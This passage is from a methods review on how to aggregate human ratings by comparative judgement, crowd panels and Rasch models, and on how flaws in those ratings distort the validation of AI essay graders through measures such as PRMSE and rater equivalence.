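Comparative judgement pools judgements without using marks. A judge sees two texts side by side and chooses the better one, usually with only a short question as guidance. Different judges see different pairs, and each text appears in many comparisons. Severe and lenient judges alike must pick one winner, so severity has no effect on the result.

Researchers then use the Bradley–Terry model to turn the choices into scores. Each text $i$ has a score $\theta_i$, and the probability that it beats text $j$ depends only on the difference between their scores:

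$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{e^{\theta_i}}{e^{\theta_i} + e^{\theta_j}}$$

Two texts with equal scores each win half the time. A text with a lead of one point wins about 73% of the time.

Suppose 15 judges compare three texts in all possible pairs. Text A beats B by 10 votes to 5, B beats C by 10 to 5, and A beats C by 12 to 3.

1. The odds that A beats B are 2 to 1. In the model, the difference between two scores is the natural logarithm of the odds, so A is $\ln 2 = .69$ above B.
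2. The odds that B beats C are also 2 to 1, so B is .69 above C.
3. A must therefore be 1.39 above C, which corresponds to odds of 4 to 1. This predicts that A will win 12 of its 15 comparisons with C, exactly as it did.
4. Only differences matter, so researchers usually set the average score to zero. A then scores .69, B scores 0 and C scores −.69.

Real choices rarely fit together this neatly, so software has to search for the scores that make the observed choices most probable. Judges don't need to see every pair, because we can estimate roughly how a text would do against some texts from its results against others. This saves a lot of work, since 50 texts form 1,225 pairs.

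The scores depend only on which texts won. If C had the best argument and A won because it was more fluent, the calculation and the fit would be the same. Reliability figures for comparative judgement have the same limitation. The usual one, scale separation reliability, runs from 0 to 1 and is high when the texts' scores are far apart relative to the uncertainty in each score.

### Crowd judges and learners' essays

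The best result for amateur judges of writing comes from Thwaites, Vandeweerd and Paquot (2025), in *Crowdsourced comparative judgement for evaluating learner texts*. They repeated an earlier experiment in which 43 people from the linguistics community had compared 50 essays by learners of English. Their judges were 37 native English speakers from Prolific, an online platform for research participants. Each judge made ten comparisons, choosing the text that seemed to be by the more advanced speaker. About 28% had some experience of grading learners' writing, compared with 70% of the earlier judges, and 8% had training in it, compared with more than 50%.

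The crowd's scale had a reliability of .944, and the linguists' scale had reached .937 after the same number of comparisons. The two rank orders correlated at .90. The crowd's work took about 12 hours and cost £336, whereas the linguists were unpaid but took several months.

Thwaites and colleagues also compared both rankings with the grades (low, medium or high) that other raters had already given the essays using a scoring guide. The grades explained 53% of the variance in the crowd's ranking and 50% in the linguists' (correlations of about .73 and .71), so by this measure the crowd did as well as the linguists. Both groups agreed much better with each other than with the earlier grades, perhaps because they had answered the same broad question. For example, both ranked one essay well above its grade of low. It was coherent and used sophisticated vocabulary, but had many spelling and grammar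 mistakes.

An essay's rank differed between the crowd and the linguists by five places out of 50 on average, and by 15 at most. Researchers comparing groups of learners could probably accept differences of this size, but a learner whose university place depended on the result might not.

Two features of the experiment made high reliability easier to reach. The essays ranged from beginner to advanced, so many choices were obvious. The software also paired essays of fairly similar quality as the results came in, which tends to inflate reliability figures. The linguists judged the same essays with the same software, so neither feature favoured the crowd unfairly. But the easy choices may have hidden a difference in skill that harder ones would reveal.

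Later work by the same team supports this suspicion. Thwaites and colleagues report that when essays were closer in quality, crowd judges could still match the linguists' validity but needed more comparisons to reach a satisfactory level. They also cite an analysis of 49 comparative judgement studies in which novices could produce reliable scales but needed more comparisons per text than experts. Linguists seem to cope with harder material. In *Is CJ a valid, reliable form of L2 writing assessment*, Thwaites, Kollias and Paquot (2024) found that judges from the linguistics community remained reliable when the essays were longer, the topics more varied and the writers closer in ability.

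#### What the judges paid attention to

A judge who notices only grammar may still put most essays in the right order, because learners' grammar, vocabulary and organisation tend to improve together. In *Comparative judgment in L2 writing assessment*, Thwaites, Jadoulle and Paquot (2025) asked crowd workers, members of the linguistics community and trained raters to judge the same 25 argumentative essays and comment after every decision, to find out what they considered. The researchers then checked whether the comments were about relevant qualities and how much of the construct (writing ability in English as a second language) the comments covered.

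The three groups' scales differed in how valid they were as assessments of the essays. According to early results in the Prolific paper, the trained raters' comments were more specific and covered a wider range of relevant features, though the crowd workers' and linguists' comments also covered an acceptable range. Training may explain some of the difference because it gives people words for what they notice. A crowd worker who feels that an essay "doesn't flow" may have spotted the same weak links between paragraphs that a trained rater can name. Still, a pool of raters who overlook part of what the scale is meant to measure is likely to misjudge unusual texts, such as a fluent essay with a poor argument.

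#### A weaker result with 400 essays

*Assessing writing quality using crowdsourced non-expert comparative judgement ratings* (Crossley, Kim and colleagues, 2025) found much less agreement. Experts used a standard scoring guide to give each of 400 essays one overall mark, and crowd workers compared the essays in pairs. The two sets of scores correlated at only .397, so they shared about 16% of their variance, although 92% of the crowd's ratings met the researchers' standard for reliability.

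It is fairer to compare this result with the .73 between the Prolific crowd and the grades from a scoring guide than with the .90, because both groups behind the .90 made paired comparisons. The gap is still large. It may come from the range of the essays, the judges or the number of comparisons, but the two experiments differ in too many ways to tell. Crossley and colleagues found that similar linguistic features predicted both sets of scores, but these features explained only 30–35% of the variance. The experts and the crowd could therefore have responded to the same surface features and disagreed about everything else.

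### Poems, stories and films

Creative work is harder for amateurs to judge because nobody can list the right answers. Psychologists often measure creativity with the Consensual Assessment Technique, which Teresa Amabile developed in the early 1980s. Participants each make the same kind of work, such as a poem or a collage. Experts in that field then rate how creative each piece is compared with the others. The experts work alone and receive no definition of creativity, scoring guide or training. If their ratings agree well enough, the researchers average them.

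An exam board decides what counts as good work and trains people to apply its mark scheme. In Amabile's method, the experts decide this themselves, so replacing them with amateurs may change what the ratings measure.

*A Comparison of Expert and Nonexpert Raters Using the Consensual Assessment Technique* (Kaufman, Baer and colleagues, 2008) tested replacing expert raters with nonexperts, using 205 short science-fiction poems, based on the haiku, that college students had written in about ten minutes. Ten published poets and 106 other students rated the poems. *Expertise, Domains, and the Consensual Assessment Technique* (Kaufman, Baer and Cole, 2009) did the same with 203 very short stories, with ten published writers as the experts.

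| | Poems | Short stories |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability of the ten experts | .832 | .924 |
| Reliability of all 106 students | .935 | .925 |
| Estimated reliability of ten students | .575 | .533 |
| Correlation between experts and all 106 students | .216 | .709 |

The full panel of students rated the poems more reliably than the full panel of poets, but this does not show that the students were better judges of poetry. For the stories, the Spearman–Brown formula implies that a single student had a reliability of about .10 and a single writer about .55, so it took 106 students to match the reliability of ten writers.

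We can also estimate how much of the disagreement was due to random error. Random error in either panel lowers the correlation between them. Dividing the observed correlation $r$ by the square root of the product of the panels' reliabilities, $R_a$ for the amateurs and $R_e$ for the experts, estimates what the correlation would be without it:

$$r_{\text{corrected}} = \frac{r}{\sqrt{R_a R_e}}$$

For the poems this gives $.216/\sqrt{.935 \times .832} = .24$, and for the stories .77. Recruiting another thousand students would therefore have made almost no difference to either result. The students' collective opinion of the poems was fairly stable, but it correlated only weakly with the poets' opinion.

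The poets also gave lower marks on average than the students, possibly because they were used to reading better poems. This cannot explain the low correlation, because lowering every mark by the same amount does not change a correlation.

Kaufman and colleagues suggest that the students did better with stories because ordinary readers know more fiction than poetry. This is plausible but hard to confirm from two kinds of writing and two different expert panels. All the writing came from students who had only a few minutes to write, and both groups would probably have agreed more if the set had included some excellent and some terrible work.

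Critics and students disagree about films too, even though films are more familiar to most people than poems or short stories. *Furious Activity vs. Understanding* (Kaufman, Baer and colleagues, 2013) summarises research by Plucker and colleagues that compared the ratings of professional critics, users of the film website IMDb, and college students with no particular experience of film. The critics' ratings correlated at .72 with the IMDb users' ratings but only at .43 with the students'. The IMDb users' and students' ratings correlated at .65.

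The IMDb users thus fell between the other two groups, which would make sense if many of them were film enthusiasts. Kaufman and Baer think this is likely because film professionals and amateur critics regularly visit such sites, but nobody tested the users' knowledge. A large online pool may contain many people who know the subject well, in which case its success is weak evidence about amateurs in general.

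### Must judges of creativity be experts?

Silvia and colleagues started a dispute about this in 2008 when they proposed a new way to score divergent-thinking tests. In one common test, people think of unusual uses for an everyday object such as a brick. Silvia and colleagues had novices rate the answers for creativity, and mentioned the Consensual Assessment Technique as a similar method whose judges were ideally, but not necessarily, experts.

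Baer (2008), in *Divergent Thinking Tests Have Problems, But This Is Not the Solution*, objected that the technique depends completely on expert judges. He argued that agreement among novices shows reliability, but not whether they would agree with experts. People's Choice Awards voters and Directors' Guild members, for example, may each agree among themselves and still prefer different films. Baer also criticised the instructions and training that Silvia and colleagues recommended for raters, because if psychologists tell raters what creativity is, high agreement may only show that the raters can follow directions.

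In *Rejoinder*, Silvia, Winterstein and Willse (2008) replied that they had not used the Consensual Assessment Technique, only a method that also relies on subjective ratings. They also asked what an expert in divergent-thinking tasks would look like, since nobody has a career in thinking of uses for a brick the way poets have one in poetry. They added that their novices' ratings were strongly related to personality and choice of college subject, and wondered whether supposedly better raters would have found even stronger relationships. Baer had already called this evidence weak, partly because it relied on treating arts students as more creative than mathematics or chemistry students.

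The disagreement is partly about what creativity means. If a creative poem is one that poets consider creative, then students who disagree with the poets are wrong by definition. A publisher who wants to know which poems will sell has no reason to accept that definition, and might learn more from the students. Similarly, Kaufman and colleagues wrote in their poetry paper that novices' opinions of films may predict ticket sales better than critics' do. Silvia's question seems hard to answer for the brick task, and Baer himself allowed that novices might be suitable judges of such tests if someone justified using them.

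Hass and colleagues later argued that people don't need special expertise to do divergent-thinking tasks, so anyone who understands the question should be able to rate the answers. Crowd workers' average ratings were reliable with enough raters and tasks, and most of these averages corresponded well with the ratings from Silvia's earlier research. But those earlier raters were also novices, so the study could not reveal a preference that novices share.

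By 2012, Kaufman and Baer would accept novice judges in research into what ordinary people consider creative, in fields where earlier studies have shown that novices' ratings are close enough to experts' for the purpose, and in cases where training has demonstrably brought novices' ratings into line with experts'. For tasks with no obvious experts, such as writing captions for photographs, they consider ratings usable but less certain. They want researchers to describe their judges' expertise or, if the judges have little, to give evidence that such people can do the job.

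Amateur raters can be trained with examples that experts have rated, which bases the training on the experts' standards rather than on a definition written by psychologists. In a 2005 study by Dollinger and Shafran, five people with a background in psychology saw drawings from an earlier study with an expert panel's ratings, then rated 20 new drawings. Their ratings correlated with those of five artists at .87 for quality and .90 for overall creativity. No untrained group rated the same drawings, so the effect of the training is unknown. With only 20 drawings, a correlation of .90 is compatible with a true value from about .76 to .96.

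### Raters of intermediate expertise

Ten teachers or graduate students may be easier to find than ten published writers and more useful than a hundred novices. Creativity researchers call such people quasi-experts, meaning that they know more about the field than novices but have no recognised standing in it. Kaufman and colleagues asked 41 quasi-experts to rate the short stories from the 2009 study and compared their ratings with the ten writers'.

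| Raters | Correlation with the ten writers |
|---|---|
| Students involved in creativity research (12) | .91 |
| English teachers (9) | .86 |
| Trainee primary teachers (10) | .80 |
| Trainee English teachers (10) | .77 |
| All 41 quasi-experts | .89 |
| All 106 novices | .72 |
| Ten novices, average of 100 random draws | .56 |

A dozen people who had studied creativity agreed with the writers more closely than 106 novices did. The choice of novices also mattered greatly, as the correlation with the writers ranged from .22 to .76 among the 100 random groups of ten. A project that hires ten crowd workers once has no way of knowing where in such a range its group falls.

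The order of the groups is less clear. The trainee English teachers agreed with the writers slightly less than the trainee primary teachers did, despite specialising in English. The creativity students may have done well because they were used to this kind of rating. With around ten people in each group, small differences could also be due to chance.

In the same paper, 15 professional engineers, 31 first-year engineering students and 274 psychology students rated the creativity of five mousetraps. The engineering students' average ratings correlated at .96 with the psychology students' and .52 with the engineers'. Kaufman and colleagues suggest that a year or less of study makes little difference in a field with such a large body of technical knowledge. This may be right, but a correlation across five objects is so imprecise that it would have to exceed about .88 to differ significantly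 from zero.

The ratings of particular qualities suggest why overall creativity was difficult to judge. Both groups of students came fairly close to the engineers in rating whether a mousetrap would work, with correlations of .78 and .79. But the engineering students' ratings of whether it opened up new perspectives on the problem had a correlation of only .02 with the engineers' ratings. Most people can imagine whether a trap will catch a mouse, but seeing what else a mechanism makes possible probably takes some knowledge of mechanisms. An AI developer could use such a pattern by giving some questions about a piece of work to amateurs and others to experts, although five mousetraps are too few to show which questions should go to which group.

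### Testing a pool before relying on it

A pool of amateurs can replace experts when the amateurs make mostly random errors and value the same qualities as the experts. Comparing essays by learners of very different ability seems to meet both conditions fairly well, but judging poems did not. People's intuitions about whether a new task meets them may be wrong, so a small test is worthwhile before paying for thousands of ratings.

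The sample should come from the work that the pool will judge, with the usual mix of easy and difficult cases. About 50 pieces are enough to detect a serious problem. If the correlation in the sample is .90, the true value probably lies between about .83 and .94, and 100 pieces would narrow this to between about .85 and .93. Several experts should rate every piece independently, because a single expert's habits could be mistaken for the truth. If one expert's ratings have a reliability of .50, the combined ratings of four experts have a reliability of .80, and those of nine have .90. The amateurs should come from the same source as the eventual pool, see the same instructions and rate the same pieces.

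The researchers then calculate each panel's reliability, the correlation between their averages, and the corrected correlation. In these two invented results, the experts are equally reliable but the problem is different:

| | Ten amateurs | A hundred amateurs |
|---|---|---|
| Amateurs' reliability | .60 | .95 |
| Experts' reliability | .90 | .90 |
| Observed correlation | .66 | .56 |
| Corrected correlation | .90 | .61 |

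The ten amateurs have the right idea of quality, but their ratings contain too much random error. According to the Spearman–Brown formula, pooling 60 such raters would raise the reliability to .90 and the observed correlation to about .81. The hundred amateurs' pooled ratings already contain very little random error, so hiring more would waste money. The project needs to train them, give them a better scoring guide, or use different raters.

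The required correlation depends on how the scores will be used. Kaufman and colleagues apply a conventional minimum of about .90 for scores that affect individuals and accept somewhat less for comparisons between groups. This is a very demanding standard for the observed correlation, because even two panels that judged exactly the same quality would correlate at only .90 if each had a reliability of .90. The correlation corrected for unreliability is therefore worth considering too, especially when the expert panel is small.

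If the scores will decide who passes, the researchers also need to compare the two panels' average marks to see whether one is more lenient. They should read the pieces on which the panels disagree most. If the ones the amateurs preferred are all fluent but inaccurate, the amateurs probably rewarded fluency and missed the errors. If there is no pattern, the experts may be able to explain what they saw.

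A good test result for a pool of amateur raters applies only to similar work. A pool that passed a test on essays by learners at all levels would need another test before judging essays by advanced learners alone.

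## How faults in human ratings pass into an AI grader's results

Any faults in the combined human ratings become part of the benchmark for the AI grader. Random error usually makes the reported agreement too low. A preference that the raters share with the AI grader can make it too high, and rater severity can shift every mark without changing the correlation. Because a single agreement figure mixes these effects, psychometricians and computer scientists have developed ways to correct human ratings, or at least to compare an AI grader fairly with imperfect raters.

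### Random error lowers the reported agreement

Suppose a group of raters has no shared bias, but each of them is somewhat inconsistent. An AI grader may predict their true scores well, but it can't predict their random errors. If $r_{\text{true}}$ is the correlation between the AI grader's marks and the true scores, and $R$ is the reliability of the human ratings, the correlation that a study observes is

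$$r_{\text{observed}} = r_{\text{true}} \times \sqrt{R}$$

Psychometricians call this loss attenuation. An AI grader with a true correlation of .80 would show a correlation of $.80 \times \sqrt{.45} = .54$ against ratings with a reliability of .45, and .72 against ratings with a reliability of .80. Test providers often apply the .70 threshold to correlations too, so the same grader would pass only against the more reliable ratings.

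The corrected correlations between amateur and expert panels reverse this calculation for both sets of ratings. For automated scoring, *Exploration of the Proportional Reduction in Mean-Squared Error for Evaluating Automated Scores* (Casabianca, McCaffrey and colleagues, 2023) corrects only for the human raters' errors, using the correlation between two raters as the reliability. This makes sense because pupils receive automated scores with their inconsistency uncorrected.

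Loukina, Madnani and colleagues (2020) demonstrated attenuation in *Using PRMSE to evaluate automated scoring systems* with simulated data, whose true scores they knew. They created 10,000 responses and four groups of raters, 200 raters in all, with average correlations between raters that ranged from .40 (poor agreement) to .80 (good agreement). They then compared the scores of one automated system, which had a true correlation of about .91, with the average marks of pairs of raters. The observed correlation was .69 with pairs from the worst group and .86 with pairs from the best. The attenuation formula gives the same figures. For example, two raters with a reliability of .40 each have a combined reliability of .57, and $.91 \times \sqrt{.57} = .69$.

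Subtracting the AI–human correlation from the human–human correlation is a common way to allow for poor raters, but it doesn't solve the problem. For the same system, the difference ranged from −.05 to −.30 depending on the raters, so the system appeared to beat people either narrowly or by a wide margin. When Loukina and colleagues assigned different raters to different systems, this measure ranked some almost perfect systems below mediocre ones.

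The attenuation formula assumes that the AI grader's errors are unrelated to the raters' errors. *Principled Evaluation with Human Labels* (Resnick, Kong and colleagues, 2021) gives an example of what can happen when they are related. Suppose people label 100 items and get 10 wrong. An AI grader that labels every item correctly will agree with them on 90. A second AI grader that makes the same 10 mistakes and 10 others will also agree with them on 90, although it is right on only 80.

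Knowing the labels are 90% accurate doesn't help distinguish these two AI graders. We would also need to know how often each one makes the same mistakes as the human raters. Resnick and colleagues consider it generally unsafe to assume that human and AI errors are unrelated. For example, a tired rater and an AI grader might both overlook a contradiction in the middle of a long essay. Overlapping errors raise the observed correlation, and correcting for attenuation then raises it further.

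### When raters and the AI grader share a preference

In an invented set of essays, the quality of the argument, $Q$, is unrelated to the length, $L$. Both have a variance of 1. A large pool of amateurs likes good arguments but likes long essays even more, and the AI grader has similar tastes:

$$\text{amateurs} = 0.6Q + 0.8L, \qquad \text{AI grader} = 0.5Q + 0.866L$$

Both sets of scores also have a variance of 1, so their correlation is the sum of the products of the matching weights: $0.6 \times 0.5 + 0.8 \times 0.866 = .99$. A study that used these amateurs as its benchmark would show almost perfect agreement. Yet the AI grader's scores correlate only .50 with the quality of the argument, so quality accounts for a quarter of their variance.

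Correcting for attenuation would not reveal the problem, because the average of a large pool of ratings contains almost no random error. The correction estimates agreement with the raters' true scores, and these amateurs' true scores include the extra credit they give for length.

Choosing an AI grader by its agreement with the amateurs can even favour the worst candidate:

| AI grader's scores | Correlation with the amateurs | Correlation with quality |
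|---|---|---|
| $0.5Q + 0.866L$ | .99 | .50 |
| $0.8Q + 0.6L$ | .96 | .80 |
| $Q$ alone | .60 | 1.00 |

A developer who repeatedly adjusted the AI grader's instructions to increase agreement would be teaching it to reward length.

Detecting such a preference requires evidence from outside the pool. Experts in argument could rate some of the essays, or researchers could pad a few essays with repetition and see whether the marks rise. In their 2024 paper on generative AI, Casabianca and colleagues recommend that experts review responses at every score level, in addition to any comparison with human ratings. They also want test providers to document their reasons for choosing the human raters, including the raters' expertise and experience.

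### Severity and the many-facet Rasch model

As the ten-essay example showed, a correlation ignores any constant difference in severity. In the same 2023 study, Casabianca and colleagues show how much a correlation can miss. They used automated scores for a picture-description question, worth up to two marks, on an English test for schoolchildren. The scores had an estimated correlation of .993 with the human true scores.

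The researchers then raised all the automated scores by the same amount, leaving their average 0.57 standard deviations from that of the true scores. The correlation was still .993, but the quadratic weighted kappa (QWK) fell from .90 to .78. On a shortened version of the test, the share of pupils whose final performance level matched the one from human marking fell from 98.8% to 92.2%. Benchmark ratings from lenient human raters would produce the same kind of gap, and a well-calibrated AI grader would look too harsh.

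Severity is harder to identify when different raters mark different work. Suppose Anna marks essays 1–50, Ben marks essays 51–100, and Anna's marks are a point lower on average. She may be more severe, or she may have received weaker essays. If both also mark the same 20 essays and Anna is a point lower on those too, severity is the better explanation, and we can adjust her marks on the essays that Ben never saw.

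The many-facet Rasch model does this for many raters and criteria at once. It describes how likely a rater is to give one mark instead of the mark just below it:

$$\log\left(\frac{P_{nijk}}{P_{nij(k-1)}}\right) = \theta_n - \delta_i - \alpha_j - \tau_{jk}$$

The left side is the logarithm of the odds that rater $j$ gives piece $n$ a mark of $k$ instead of $k-1$ on criterion $i$. The terms on the right side are:

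- $\theta_n$, the quality of the piece, which is what the researchers want to estimate.
- $\delta_i$, the difficulty of the criterion. A summary may find it easier to earn a high mark for accuracy than for covering all the important points.
- $\alpha_j$, the rater's severity.
- $\tau_{jk}$, the difficulty of the step from $k-1$ to $k$ for this rater. If a rater rarely uses the ends of the scale, the first step up is very easy and the last one very hard, so these values are far apart.

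For example, suppose a piece has a quality of 1, the criterion has a difficulty of 0, and the step from 4 to 5 has a difficulty of 0.5. For a rater of average severity ($\alpha = 0$), the log-odds of a 5 rather than a 4 are 0.5, so if the rater gives one of these two scores, the chance of a 5 is 62%. For a rater with a severity of 1, the log-odds are −0.5 and the chance is 38%.

Software searches for the values that make all the observed ratings most probable. This works only if the raters have marked some of the same pieces or are linked through other raters who have. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish suggest three to five ratings for each piece, as well as overlap between raters. If separate teams mark separate batches, there is no way to compare the teams' severity, even if each piece has plenty of ratings.

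#### Correcting the ratings of news summaries

Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish applied this model to the ratings of news summaries in which they had found severe and lenient raters. OpenAI researchers had collected the ratings to compare summaries from 19 sources. Most of the sources were language models, and the rest were human writers and a method that copied an article's first three sentences. The data contained 6,312 ratings of summaries of 639 articles. Raters agreed even less about coherence (a QWK of .31) than about factual accuracy.

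Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish used the Rasch model to estimate the quality of each summary, then ranked the sources by their average estimated quality. They compared this ranking with one based on the original marks and another from a simpler statistical model without rater terms. T5 was the best language model on the original marks, followed by a model trained on summaries from the same news source and then one trained with human feedback. In the simpler statistical model, the language model trained with human feedback moved ahead of the one trained on news summaries. Adding the rater terms changed the ranking more. The model trained with human feedback had received many marks from severe raters, including one who avoided the ends of the scale.

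The ranking of AI systems can therefore depend on which raters scored each system. It is less certain that the corrected ranking is more accurate, because the study had no independent measure of the summaries' quality. Many summaries had ratings from only one person. The researchers also could not estimate a single model covering all 19 sources, so they fitted a separate model for each. Comparing the sources therefore assumes that the separate scales are comparable. The researchers describe the work as a proof of concept.

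The model measures severity only relative to the group, so the correction still leaves it uncertain whether the severe raters or the lenient majority were right. Including some pieces whose marks experts had already agreed on would give the scale a fixed reference, provided those marks were sound.

Researchers can use a similar approach to place AI graders on a human scale. Sachdeva and Boudol (2026), in *Rating the Raters*, used social media comments that 11,143 people had rated for hatefulness. They fixed the comments' scores and the questions' difficulties at the values estimated from the human ratings, then estimated the severity of nine AI graders. They also built a separate scale from the AI graders' ratings alone. It ranked the comments much as the human scale did (rank correlation .916), even though the AI graders differed from people in severity and in how they used the answer options.

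Another fault was not visible from the AI graders' level of agreement. On a question about violence, their Krippendorff's alpha, an agreement statistic that corrects for chance, was .758, but the thresholds between the answer options were out of order, so a higher option did not reliably require a more violent comment. Merging some of the options might repair such a question.

### Comparing an AI grader with imperfect raters

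#### Predicting the true score

Proportional reduction in mean squared error (PRMSE) measures how well an AI grader's marks predict the raters' true scores. If $M$ is the AI grader's mark, $T$ the true score and $\sigma_T^2$ the variance of the true scores,

$$\text{PRMSE} = 1 - \frac{\text{average of }(M-T)^2}{\sigma_T^2}$$

A value of 1 means perfect prediction, and 0 means that the AI grader does no better than giving every essay the average mark. Nobody can observe $T$ directly, but researchers can estimate the raters' error variance from the differences between two people's marks on the same essays. They then subtract this variance from the average squared difference between the AI grader's marks and the human marks.

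Suppose the true scores have a variance of 1 and a single rater's errors have a variance of .25. If the average squared difference between the AI grader's marks and that rater's marks is .55, the rater's errors account for .25 of it and the AI grader's errors for the other .30. PRMSE is then $1 - .30/1 = .70$. If the rater were much less consistent, with an error variance of 1, the average squared difference would rise to 1.30. Subtracting the rater's error variance would still leave .30, so PRMSE would stay at .70.

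The main advantage of PRMSE is its stability across groups of raters. In the simulation by Loukina and colleagues, PRMSE for one system stayed between .76 and .82 across all four groups, close to the correct value of .80, while a similar measure without the correction ranged from .43 to .71. PRMSE is also sensitive to severity. When Casabianca and colleagues shifted the marks for the picture question, PRMSE fell from .986 to .661, but the correlation did not change.

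Estimating PRMSE requires many double-marked responses. Loukina and colleagues recommend at least 1,000 randomly chosen responses with two human marks each, or perhaps 500 if the raters correlate above .65. With 100 responses and poor raters, they sometimes got estimates around 1.6, which is impossible for a real PRMSE. By comparison, the AP Chinese study by Jiao and colleagues had 30 responses to each task.

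The method assumes that raters' errors average to zero and are unrelated to which piece they are marking or how good it is. To make this more plausible, Loukina and colleagues advise spreading the work among several raters so that one person's habits don't affect the whole set. They leave open how well the method works when some pieces are harder to mark than others.

Researchers also have not agreed on a pass mark. Casabianca and colleagues found a question with a QWK of .86 but a PRMSE of only .25. *Creating and Evaluating K-12 GenAI Assessment Graders Through Context Engineering* (2026) uses PRMSE alongside QWK to evaluate generative AI graders in schools.

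#### How many people is the AI grader worth?

An exam board may find it easier to interpret a comparison with a panel of people. Resnick and colleagues define an AI grader's rater equivalence as the smallest number of human raters whose combined judgement scores at least as well as the AI grader. The calculation has four steps:

1. Set aside some human ratings as the standard, and score the AI grader against one of these raters at a time. Average the results.
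2. Form panels of one, two, three or more people from the remaining ratings, and combine each panel's judgements.
3. Score these panels against the same standard.
4. Find the panel size at which people match the AI grader.

In one example, the AI grader did better than a single rater and slightly worse than two, which gave it a rater equivalence of 1.96. A poor method of combining the raters' judgements makes the human raters look worse and the AI grader look better.

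This figure depends heavily on which people the AI grader is compared with. In a simplified version that uses correlations and averages each panel's ratings, an AI grader with a true correlation of .80 is worth about 2.2 raters if each rater has a reliability of .45, but less than half a rater if each has a reliability of .80. "As good as two raters" is therefore hard to interpret without a description of the raters.

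Panel members don't have to come from the same group as the people who set the standard. Resnick and colleagues mention a course in which students grading one another could form the panels and a professor could set the standard. The result would show how many student graders it takes to match the AI grader when both are judged against the professor's grades.

Scoring against one rater at a time suits tasks in which disagreement reflects legitimate differences of opinion, such as whether a joke is funny. It can also suit tasks with a correct answer if mistakes on obvious cases matter more than mistakes on borderline ones. If nobody can check the correct answer and all mistakes are equally harmful, Resnick and colleagues found no method they could justify in theory. They proved that no panel size is guaranteed to give the same result as the correct answers. In some cases, scoring against a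 single rater puts two AI graders in the right order, but scoring against a panel of three puts them in the wrong order.

#### Replacing one rater at a time

*The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) presents a test that gives a yes-or-no answer. It calls for at least three human raters and 50 to 100 pieces of work. The test leaves out each human rater in turn and checks whether that person or the AI grader agrees more closely with the remaining raters.

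Suppose Anna gives an essay a 4, while Ben, Clara and the AI grader each give it a 5. When Anna is left out, the AI grader matches both remaining raters and she matches neither, so the AI grader wins. When Ben is left out, he and the AI grader are equally close to Anna and Clara, and the tie counts in favour of both.

The AI grader might be at least as close as Anna on 80% of the essays, and Anna at least as close as the AI grader on 65%. A significance test then checks whether the AI grader's share exceeds Anna's share minus an allowance for the cost of human work. The researchers repeat the test for Ben and Clara and correct for running several tests. The AI grader passes overall if it passes this test against at least half of the people. Because of the allowance, it can pass even if it is slightly worse than a person.

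The test uses the remaining raters' views in place of the correct answer. It also requires the same people to rate all or most of the work, which crowd workers seldom do. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) removes this requirement. It repeatedly draws a few human ratings for each piece, replaces one with the AI grader's rating, and measures how much agreement within the group changes. By default, disagreement may rise by at most 10%. If the human raters' agreement is .60, their disagreement is .40 and may rise to .44, so agreement may fall to .56.

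Omar and colleagues tried 18 language models on up to 20 datasets. With a standard prompt, the models passed the test in 71 of 201 cases (35%). When the researchers chose the best of five kinds of prompt for each case, the models passed in 95 (47%). The result depended mainly on the task. The researchers recommend the test only when agreement among human raters is at least .20, because otherwise the raters may have no common view for the AI grader to reproduce.

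Omar and colleagues also warn that an AI grader can pass the test while disagreeing with a smaller group in the rater pool. In a pool of 80 amateurs and 20 experts, for example, a grader could pass despite serious disagreement with the experts. They suggest running the test separately within each group, which is possible only if the data show which group each rater belongs to.

### The length example again

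None of these methods detects a preference that all the raters share. The length example shows how misleading their results can be. We can compare the AI grader that rewards length with an ideal one that measures only argument quality, assuming each amateur in that pool has a reliability of .25. The rater equivalence figures use the simplified calculation with correlations.

| | AI grader that rewards length | AI grader that measures only quality |
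|---|---|---|
| Correlation with quality | .50 | 1.00 |
| PRMSE with amateurs as the benchmark | .99 | .20 |
| Rater equivalence | About 207 amateurs | About 1.7 amateurs |

The AI grader that rewards length would very probably pass the alternative annotator test as well, because its marks correlate at .99 with the amateurs' common view, while a typical amateur's correlate at only .50. If the amateurs were more consistent, the ideal AI grader might fail. With a reliability of .45 each, a typical amateur's marks would correlate at .67 with the common view, higher than the ideal AI grader's .60.

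The calculations are correct in each case, but they measure how well an AI grader reproduces the amateurs' judgement, which is the wrong standard for the quality of an argument. If the benchmark came from experts who judged only the argument, the ideal AI grader would score better on every measure.

### Agreement with one colleague and agreement with an average

Studies often support an AI grader by reporting that it agrees with people more than people agree with each other. This can be misleading if the study compares the AI grader with the average of many raters but compares each person with only one other rater. An average contains less random error than a single rating, so it is easier to agree with.

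Suppose individual raters have a reliability of .50, and the AI grader has a true correlation of .65. Attenuation gives these results:

| | Correlation with one other rater | Correlation with the average of ten other raters |
|---|---|---|
| One human rater | .50 | .67 |
| AI grader | .46 | .62 |

The human rater does better in both columns. A study that reported .62 for the AI grader and .50 for people would reach the opposite conclusion because those numbers, though correct, come from different columns. The average must also exclude the marks of the human rater being compared with it. Including them would raise the human correlation from .67 to .74 and give people an unfair advantage.

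A study can compare scores with a single rater's or with an average of several raters' scores, depending on its purpose, but it must use the same comparison for people and the AI grader. Loukina and colleagues found that averaging more raters brought the observed agreement closer to the system's agreement with the true scores. In their simulation, stable estimates required at least ten extra ratings per response, which they considered too expensive for most projects. The alternative annotator test keeps the comparison the same by leaving out one person and comparing both that person and the AI grader with the remaining raters.

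A mismatch can also make an AI grader look worse than it is. Resnick and colleagues imagine a company that rejects a language model for moderating comments because it matches the majority vote of human raters only 80% of the time. Individual raters also disagree with the majority, so the company should first check how often a single rater matches the majority vote of the others. If that rate is 75%, the model may be a better choice than a single rater.

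Even when a study compares both AI graders and humans with single human raters, the best of many results can make the AI graders look better than they are. Jiao and colleagues report that on each of the four AP Chinese tasks, at least one AI grader agreed with a human rater more than the two humans agreed with each other. But with ten AI graders and two human raters, there were 20 comparisons per task. For the overall marks, the AI grader's agreement with a human was higher than the humans' agreement with each other in 11 of the 80 comparisons, and six of those were on the task where the humans agreed least.

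Averaging several AI graders but not the human raters creates a further imbalance. On one email task, the combined marks of nine AI graders had a QWK of .78 with one human rater, compared with .68 between the two humans. The average of two human raters might also have agreed better with a third, but the study had only two.

A fair comparison can still set a low standard when the raters are inconsistent. If two raters' marks correlate at .25, an AI grader's marks need to correlate with the true scores at just over .50 to agree with one rater better than the other rater does. The required correlation rises to more than .89 if the raters' marks correlate at .80.

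## AI essay graders compared with different kinds of marker

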